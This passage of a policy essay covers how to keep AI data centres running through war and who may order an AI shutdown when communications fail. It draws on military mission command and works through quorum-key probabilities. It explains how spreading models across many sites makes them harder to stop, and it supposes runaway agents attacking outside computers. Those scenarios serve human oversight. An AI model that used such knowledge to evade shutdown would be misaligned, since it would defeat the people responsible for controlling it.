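Some systems also depend on each other. *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (2010) uses the example of Italy's 2003 blackout, where power stations relied on a communications network for control and that network relied on the stations for power. In its model, the loss of one station could spread back and forth between the two networks until more than half of the system was down. The real blackout began with the failure of power lines from Switzerland, but the danger applies to interdependent networks in general. According to *Cascading Failures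 in Complex Networks* (2020), a network on its own tends to shrink gradually as parts fail at random, while networks that depend on each other can collapse abruptly. Grid operators would create this kind of loop if they came to rely on AI models in the data centres they supply.

In a war, sites in different places can fail from the same cause, because one enemy can attack several of them. Three Yandex sites were hit even though they were in different regions.

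### Underground, abroad or in orbit

Putting a data centre underground protects the chips from most drones. Larry Hall, who sells bunkers, estimated that this doubles the cost of the building, but the total would rise by a smaller proportion because AI chips are so expensive. Epoch AI estimates about $12 million per megawatt for construction and $15 million per megawatt for servers. If going underground doubled the entire construction cost, the total would rise from $27 million to $39 million per megawatt, or 44%. The increase might be smaller, since Hall's figure excluded power and cooling, but nobody is known to have built a gigawatt campus underground, and the digging could bring unexpected problems.

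A data centre in a bunker also depends on equipment at the surface. Nearly all the electricity a data centre uses becomes heat, so a gigawatt campus needs enormous cooling equipment above ground, along with power lines and cables. An enemy who destroyed these would shut down the chips without damaging them. The owner could restart the chips after repairs, which is much better than waiting for new ones.

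Using data centres abroad can be cheap, especially for stored copies, because the owner can rent existing space. It also puts the machines out of reach of an enemy unwilling to attack the host country. The Digital Economic Security Lab stresses that this requires trustworthy allies. Estonia has tried to reduce the legal risk by keeping copies of important state records in Luxembourg, under an agreement that protects the servers much as if they were in an embassy. Such an agreement can't guarantee that the cables will stay open or that a future government will honour it. The host may also become a target, as the Emirates did. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, the plan for the Stargate campus there is now reportedly under review.

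Orbital data centres are the least developed of the three. The start-up Starcloud put a single Nvidia H100 into orbit in November 2025. That month, Google researchers estimated that solar-powered computing in space could not compete with the cost of electricity on the ground until launch prices fell to about $200 per kilogram, which might happen by the mid-2030s. Until then, orbit is too expensive for more than small or experimental systems.

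Drones can't reach a satellite carrying AI chips, but its path is predictable, and the United States, Russia, China and India have all shown that they can destroy satellites. The chips would also be hard to repair. The owner would depend on launch companies, radio links and ground stations, and the KA-SAT attackers disabled thousands of customers' connections without attacking the satellite itself.

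| Site | Extra cost | New dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Underground | Perhaps up to 44% for AI data centres | Cooling, power and cables at the surface |
| Abroad | Low for copies, higher for large AI systems | The host government, the cloud company and long cables |
| In orbit | Very high at present | Launch companies, radio links and ground stations |

For most governments, copies abroad are the best value. Bunkers make more sense for a small number of chips that do military work and can't leave the country.

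### The more sites there are, the harder AI is to stop

Baran wanted a network that an enemy could silence only by destroying every station. Similarly, if an AI system can run at any of its sites, people trying to stop it would have to shut it down at all of them. Suppose a stop order has a 1% chance of failing at each site, independently of the others. The chance that the system keeps running somewhere is then 18% with 20 sites and 96% with 330.

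The difficulty depends on how the sites work together.

| How the work is spread | If an enemy destroys one site | If the owner wants to stop the system |
|---|---|---|
| Stored copies | The model survives | Someone must find every copy, though none does anything until it runs |
| Serving from many sites | The service loses capacity | Every site must stop |
| Training in step | The run halts | Stopping any one site is enough |
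| Training separately and merging | The run continues | Every site must stop |

The newer methods are thus easier to protect than training in step, but harder to stop. Decoupled DiLoCo could even make losing the central synchroniser more dangerous. In the published procedure, each site stops when a step count from the synchroniser reaches a target. If an enemy destroyed the synchroniser, the count would stop rising, and the sites might go on training their separate copies until somebody intervened. Google's engineers could easily add a time limit, and may already have done so.

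Volunteer networks are even harder to supervise. In the run by Avraham and colleagues, each machine held only one of seven parts of the model, and nobody had the whole model. An inspector who visited one contributor would find a home computer holding a fragment of a model. But every calculation had to pass through all seven parts, so removing all the machines that held any one part would have stopped the run. The organisers could also have refused new arrivals and let the run shrink as people left, at about 15 a day.

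These networks are still too small to train a leading model. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (December 2025) estimated that the largest had used about a thousandth of the computing used to train the biggest models, but that they were growing about 20-fold a year, against fivefold for the biggest models. If both trends held, the networks would catch up in about five and a half years, but Epoch thought such projects were unlikely to gather enough chips to train a leading model this decade. The 2026 run bears this out so far. It took about 2.6 × 10²² operations, by the usual rule of six operations per parameter for each piece of text. That is no more than earlier volunteer projects used and about a fortieth of the limit in MIRI's draft treaty. The limit would become much harder to enforce if a later project were a hundred times larger.

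A country could spread its AI computing across twenty or thirty large sites, a middle option between one campus and thousands of home computers. With spare capacity and separate power supplies, these sites would be much harder to attack than a single campus, and there would still be few enough for a regulator to inspect. Epoch AI considers AI chips easy to track when they are in a few huge data centres, or in a larger number of big ones joined by dedicated fibre.

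This compromise works better within a country than between rivals. A national regulator can keep a secret list of every site's location. Under a treaty between the United States and China, each side would need to know where the other's chips were, and could use that information to target them in a war.

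## Who should be able to order a shutdown when communications fail?

If an AI system runs at only one site, people there should be able to stop it, within limits their superiors set beforehand. A model that runs at many sites is harder, because stopping it everywhere affects people no local manager can see. The power to stop it everywhere is safer with a quorum whose members are in different places than with one office or with every site manager. Armies have long faced a related problem when commanders lose touch with units that still have to act.

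### Mission command

Mission command is a doctrine in which commanders state the aim and subordinates decide how to reach it. It began in Prussia, whose generals reformed their army after Napoleon defeated it at Jena in 1806. They had seen that officers in the field often understood a battle better than the general staff did. By mid-century, armies also moved too fast and over too wide an area for one person to direct. Helmuth von Moltke, chief of the general staff from 1857, believed no plan was reliable beyond the first clash with the enemy's main force, so he issued only the most essential orders. The German army wrote this approach into its regulations in 1888.

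The U.S. Army's *Mission Command* (2019) sets out the American version, which has seven principles: competence, mutual trust, shared understanding, commander's intent, mission orders, disciplined initiative and acceptance of risk. The commander's intent is a short paragraph stating an operation's purpose and the situation that should exist when it ends. Soldiers two levels down should be able to remember it.

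A subordinate whose orders no longer fit the situation has to consider whether a new action would serve the commander's intent, and whether its benefits outweigh the risk of disrupting the wider operation. If there is time, the subordinate tries to reach the commander first. If there isn't, or the commander can't be reached, the Army requires the subordinate to act and report later. Commanders remain responsible for what their subordinates do with this delegated authority.

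The Army's example is the invasion of Sicily in July 1943, when winds of up to 40 knots scattered 3,400 American paratroopers far from their landing zones. Small groups attacked whatever was near them, cut communication lines and blocked roads. Some German reports put their numbers at ten times the true figure.

The paratroopers could improvise because almost any damage they did helped the invasion, but an AI operator who stops the wrong system may hurt their own side. In that respect, a shutdown is more like operations that the Army recommends controlling more tightly, such as river crossings and air assaults, where one unit's mistake can ruin the others' work.

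### The Air Force loosens central control

The US Air Force was slower to delegate, partly because it had to share scarce aircraft across a whole theatre of war. For more than 45 years its main principle was "centralized control, decentralized execution". In 2021 it changed this to "centralized command, distributed control, and decentralized execution". The Mitchell Institute's *Applying Centralized Command, Distributed Control, and Decentralized Execution to Modern Air Operations* (2023) calls the change quiet but radical, because it separates the authority to command from the work of control.

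The U.S. Air Force's *Command and Control* (2025) allows the theatre's air commander to give subordinate commanders specified powers to plan and direct operations. Each of them needs the authority, capability and capacity to use those powers. A technician with permission to stop a model but no working key has authority without capability, and one technician watching 50 systems probably lacks capacity.

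Some of these powers apply only under conditions that a plan sets in advance, often for a limited time. The Air Force warns that giving subordinates too little authority may encourage them to exceed it, while giving them too much can lead to chaotic, uncoordinated operations.

Galey (2026), an Air Force major, goes further in *Shared Understanding, Distributed Judgment*, arguing that the Air Force should share information as widely as possible but leave most decisions to subordinates. Galey would keep decisions at the top only if they carry a high risk of escalation, use extremely scarce resources or have irreversible strategic consequences. Anyone who wanted to add to this short list would have to justify it.

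By that test, authority to stop AI is easier to delegate than authority to restart it, because restarting an agent that really was attacking other computers could do irreversible damage. A local manager might therefore be allowed to stop a system but need approval from elsewhere to restart it.

### Van Creveld and the search for certainty

In *Command in War* (1985), the military historian Martin van Creveld describes the history of command as an endless search for certainty about the enemy, the surroundings and one's own forces. This search helps explain why commanders keep taking decisions back from subordinates. The telegraph, radio and helicopter each gave commanders new possibilities, but also new limitations. Van Creveld concludes that armies have usually improved command more by working around the limits of the technology they had than by adopting better technology.

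An organisation that lacks information can try to collect more, or it can arrange the work so that each part needs less. Van Creveld prefers the second approach. For AI shutdown, the first would mean more monitoring and more links to the control centre. The second could mean a rule simple enough for night-shift staff to apply, or a licence that expires even if nobody knows the control centre is gone.

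### Why practice falls short

Armed forces have published mission command doctrine but struggled to practise it. Before the 2019 revision, General Stephen Townsend, then head of the Army's training command, said that many soldiers found the idea "confusing or insincere", according to the U.S. Army's *TRADOC CG emphasizes the importance of mission command*. Mandatory training had left junior leaders few chances to lead. The Air Force conceded in 2025 that it still preferred central control and that it distributed control only under certain conditions. Galey calls the principles of mission command "under-realized in practice".

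One cause is that American forces spent about three decades fighting enemies who could rarely cut their communications. Better communications also tempt senior commanders to interfere. Research summarised in Air University's *Mission Command* describes senior commanders who watch live data and feel compelled to step in when a subordinate does something slightly unexpected. The subordinates then lose the habit of making decisions.

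The same could easily happen at an AI company. If headquarters makes every shutdown decision for five years, a site manager who loses contact will probably keep trying to call back rather than order a shutdown. The Army expects subordinates to practise initiative before communications break down, and operators could do so by carrying out small, real shutdowns without asking first.

### Does AI move decisions up or down?

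*The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* argues that AI can either centralize or decentralize command. Software that combines drone video, satellite images and reports may give headquarters such a full picture that generals want to direct every small action. But AI that runs on drones and vehicles can help a unit decide what to do when it has no connection.

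There is good evidence that headquarters are gaining new abilities. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that an Army corps using the Maven Smart System needed 20 people for targeting work that had taken 2,000 in 2003. American regional and functional commands around the world have since adopted such tools. Headquarters can now keep work in one place that they once had to distribute.

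Smaller staffs are also easier to disperse. *AI is about to radically alter military command structures* (2025) predicts that AI agents will take over routine staff work and make command posts smaller and harder to destroy. An Army document from 2026 calls using large, static command posts against a modern enemy "suicidal", according to DefenseScoop's *Hiding in the spectrum*. But dispersing a headquarters doesn't necessarily give anyone below it more authority.

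In *Mission Command’s Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management*, Matei and Reed (2025) want AI to send plenty of information up the chain of command and only a carefully chosen part of it down. They point to DELTA, which serves the whole Ukrainian military and uses AI to find enemy equipment in thousands of video streams. They acknowledge that seeing so much could tempt senior leaders to "hover over every tactical decision".

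This filtering may work well for finding tanks, but an operator who sees only what the AI selects will have trouble judging whether the AI is faulty and should be shut down. People under pressure also tend to accept a machine's recommendations without checking them. A local operator therefore needs evidence from outside the system, such as separate network logs or a call from another site.

Jensen and Kwon (2025), in *The U.S. Army, Artificial Intelligence, and Mission Command*, imagine soldiers giving their intent directly to a swarm of machines, which would decide how to carry it out. They think this would strengthen mission command. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) questions whether all of mission command's principles can apply to machines. Responsibility is an obvious difficulty, because nobody could discipline a fully autonomous shutdown system, like the one OpenAI wants, for stopping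 the wrong model. The person who set its limits would have to answer for the mistake.

### Deciding before the emergency

Burak Oktenli argues in RUSI's *The Hour That Worked* that people should make the hardest decisions before an operation, when they have time to check the facts. He compares two American attacks on Iran. In June 2025, planners had matched each weapon to its target well before the bombers took off. In the much larger campaign that began in February 2026, American forces used AI to speed up targeting and hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. One missile struck a school in Minab and killed at least 156 people, most of them children. Preliminary findings indicate that the targeting data was about nine years old.

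The comparison is suggestive, but it doesn't show that AI caused the mistake. Oktenli acknowledges that a few nuclear sites that planners had watched for years were easier targets, and that outdated information led to wrong strikes long before AI. He argues that nothing in the faster process forced anyone to check how old the data was.

This approach suits shutdown better than it suits bombing, because planners can list the danger signs in peacetime, and operators would then only have to check for them. No list will cover everything, so operators would still need a statement of intent, such as "prevent agents at this site from damaging outside computers, and keep medical services running if you can".

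### What a local operator would need

Suppose a night manager at a data centre sees AI agents opening thousands of connections to outside computers and can't reach the control centre. To decide well, the manager would need to know:

- which systems run in the building, and who depends on them;
- which danger signs justify stopping each system;
- whether the same system is running elsewhere, since stopping one copy may achieve little;
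- whether the control centre is lost or only the connection to it.

People on site often couldn't be sure what state the control centre was in. A second, independent communication route would help. If each route is down 1% of the time and their failures are unrelated, a site with one route is cut off for about 88 hours a year, compared with about 53 minutes for a site with two.

Losing contact is by itself a poor reason for a shutdown, because an enemy could cut cables and wait for nervous managers to shut down the country's AI. It would be safer to give the site wider authority only when both communication routes fail and the manager also sees a listed danger sign. This authority would end when contact returned.

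Even a short wait would be too long for some systems, so the manager could have permanent authority to stop agents that can reach outside computers and to pause training runs. A hospital's model needs more protection, so the manager might be allowed to return it to an earlier version but not turn it off. The crews who use air-defence software should control it, since they can see what is in the sky and take over by hand.

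Managers also need to know what will happen to them if they are wrong. Under the Army's 1941 field manual, inaction warranted more severe censure than an error of judgement. That rule makes sense for decisions about shutting down runaway agents, but not hospital systems. A company or legislature could protect anyone who followed the listed conditions in good faith. Without that protection, most employees would probably rather wait than risk blame for an outage.

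### Stopping a model that other people share

A serious objection to borrowing mission command for AI is that a data-centre manager may be serving customers on three continents, while an Army captain who acts alone mostly affects one part of the battlefield.

How serious a mistaken shutdown at one site is depends on whether the other sites can take over its work. Suppose a company serves a model from 20 equal sites, each using 80% of its capacity. If one manager stops the model at their site, the other 19 can take over by running at about 84%, and customers may notice nothing. If five managers do so, the remaining 15 sites would need to run at about 107%, so some customers would lose service. A single false alarm that reached every site could easily cause such an outage.

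If one of the 20 sites shuts down a shared model, the other 19 have enough spare capacity to take over its requests. A mistaken local shutdown is therefore harmless, but a justified one is also ineffective because people can still use the model. Local authority is better suited to systems tied to one site, such as an agent running on that site's machines. An order to stop a shared model needs to reach every site and come from people who have considered everyone who uses it.

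The objection applies fully where there is no spare capacity, or where one site does a job that the others can't, such as updating a model during training. Managers there should have narrower powers than managers at sites that could stop without disrupting anyone else.

### How many keys should a shutdown need?

Suppose five sites each hold a key that can sign an order to stop AI everywhere. In a war, each site has a 30% chance of being lost, meaning it can't sign in time. Each also has a 5% chance of being compromised, meaning an enemy gains the use of its key through theft, bribery or threats. Assume for now that what happens at one site doesn't affect the others.

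With n sites and a quorum of k keys, let p be the chance of losing a site and q the chance that an enemy suborns it. The binomial formula gives the chance of each kind of failure:

P(unable to stop) = Σ C(n, i) (1 − p)ⁱ pⁿ⁻ⁱ, for i from 0 to k − 1

P(false stop) = Σ C(n, j) qʲ (1 − q)ⁿ⁻ʲ, for j from k to n

Suppose five sites hold one key each, and each site independently has a 30% chance of being lost. If a shutdown order needs two keys, it fails if fewer than two sites survive. The chance of that is 0.3⁵ + 5 × 0.7 × 0.3⁴, or about 3.1%, where the factor of 5 counts the ways exactly one site can survive.

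| Keys needed | Unable to stop AI | False stop |
|---|---|---|
| The only key, at a single site | 30% | 5% |
| Any one of five | 0.24% | 22.6% |
| Any two of five | 3.1% | 2.3% |
| Any three of five | 16.3% | 0.12% |

Requiring two keys out of five is better than relying on a single site, because a genuine shutdown order is more likely to get through and an enemy is less likely to forge one. If any one key is enough, a genuine order is almost certain to get through, but an enemy has five chances to forge one. Requiring three keys nearly rules out forgery, but leaves about a one-in-six chance that nobody can stop the AI.

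The best number of keys depends on how the harm of failing to stop the AI compares with the harm of a false stop. If there is a 20% chance that a war will require a shutdown, two keys do the least expected harm as long as failing to stop the AI is between about 0.8 and 36 times as bad as a false stop. Three keys are better below that range, where hospital models may fall, and one key is better above it. The range is wide enough that planners can choose two keys without precise estimates of harm.

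### When the sites are not independent

The table's figures hold only if the sites fail independently, and an enemy will try to make them fail together. Suppose the 30% is the chance that the enemy finds the key sites, and that it would then destroy all five. The chance of being unable to stop AI is then 30% however many keys the order needs, the same as with a single site.

Shared software also weakens protection against false orders. If all five sites use the same signing program, and an enemy has a 2% chance of finding a flaw that exposes every key, the risk of a false stop when three keys are required rises from 0.12% to about 2.1%. Different programs and suppliers would reduce this risk but cost more to maintain.

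Law can create a single point of failure even if the equipment has none. Suppose the five key-holders may sign only after an order from one minister, and an attack has a 30% chance of putting that minister out of reach. Even with a two-key quorum, the chance of being unable to stop AI rises to about 32%, higher than with a single site. Lieu's draft bill would have this weakness if key-holders had to wait for the Secretary of Homeland Security. To avoid it, the law would need to let key-holders act without the minister under conditions set in advance.

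A compromised site can also refuse to sign a genuine order. When those refusals are included, the chance that a two-key order fails rises from 3.1% to about 5%.

### Keys that let AI run

With a dead-man's switch, the key-holders sign licences that let AI keep running, which reverses the effects of losing keys and of an enemy capturing them. If running requires two of the five keys, there is a 3.1% chance that too few sites survive and the AI stops when nobody wanted it to, and a 2.3% chance that an enemy controls two keys and can keep it running after the honest holders have refused.

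The change also affects how many holders must agree to stop the AI. If any two of the five can order a stop, they can do so even when the other three disagree, but if any two can license the AI to run, at least four must refuse before it stops. A country that wanted any two holders to be able to stop the AI by refusing would have to require four signatures for a licence. It would then face a 47% chance of losing so many sites that the AI stopped by accident.

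Long licences reduce that risk but delay a deliberate stop. A country that combined them with stop orders could use two separate sets of five keys, requiring two keys from one set to order an immediate stop and two from the other to renew a week-long licence.

### Four ways to assign the authority

The table compares the quorum with three simpler arrangements, using the same invented probabilities. Its figures for local authority are based on 20 hypothetical sites whose managers can stop only their own machines.

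| Who can order a stop | Unable to stop AI everywhere | False shutdown | Speed | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One centre | 30% | 5%, affecting everything | Fast while the centre survives | Clear, since one office decides |
| One centre with a successor | 9% | 6–10%, affecting everything | Slower during the handover | Clear if everyone knows when authority passed |
| Any two of five key-holders | 3.1% | 2.3%, affecting everything | Depends on the second holder to reply | Signatures show who agreed, but refusals may leave no record |
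| Local managers | Over 99% | 64% that at least one site stops; almost no chance that all do | Fastest at each site | Shared by the manager and whoever delegated the authority |

The risk of giving a successor its own key depends on when that key works. If both keys always work, an enemy could steal either one. Letting the successor's key work only after the centre is lost lowers the risk, but the machines then need a reliable way to detect that loss.

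With local authority, some managers will almost certainly be lost, but that probability overstates the risk of failing to stop AI everywhere, because an attack that kills a manager may also destroy the machines. False stops are more common than with one centre, but each affects only a twentieth of the system. On average they stop 5% of capacity, the same as with one centre, and they are very unlikely to stop all of it at once.

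A country could combine arrangements. Local managers could stop dangerous agents on their own machines, while a quorum kept the power to stop a shared model everywhere. The Air Force similarly delegates some decisions and reserves others. This split would avoid part of the trouble Iran had in 2026, when local commanders held authority that the centre could not easily take back.

Naming a successor is the cheapest improvement for a government that relies on one official. In this example, doing so cuts the chance of being unable to stop AI from 30% to 9%, as long as the successor works at a different location, has a working key and can use it without waiting for proof that the first official is dead.
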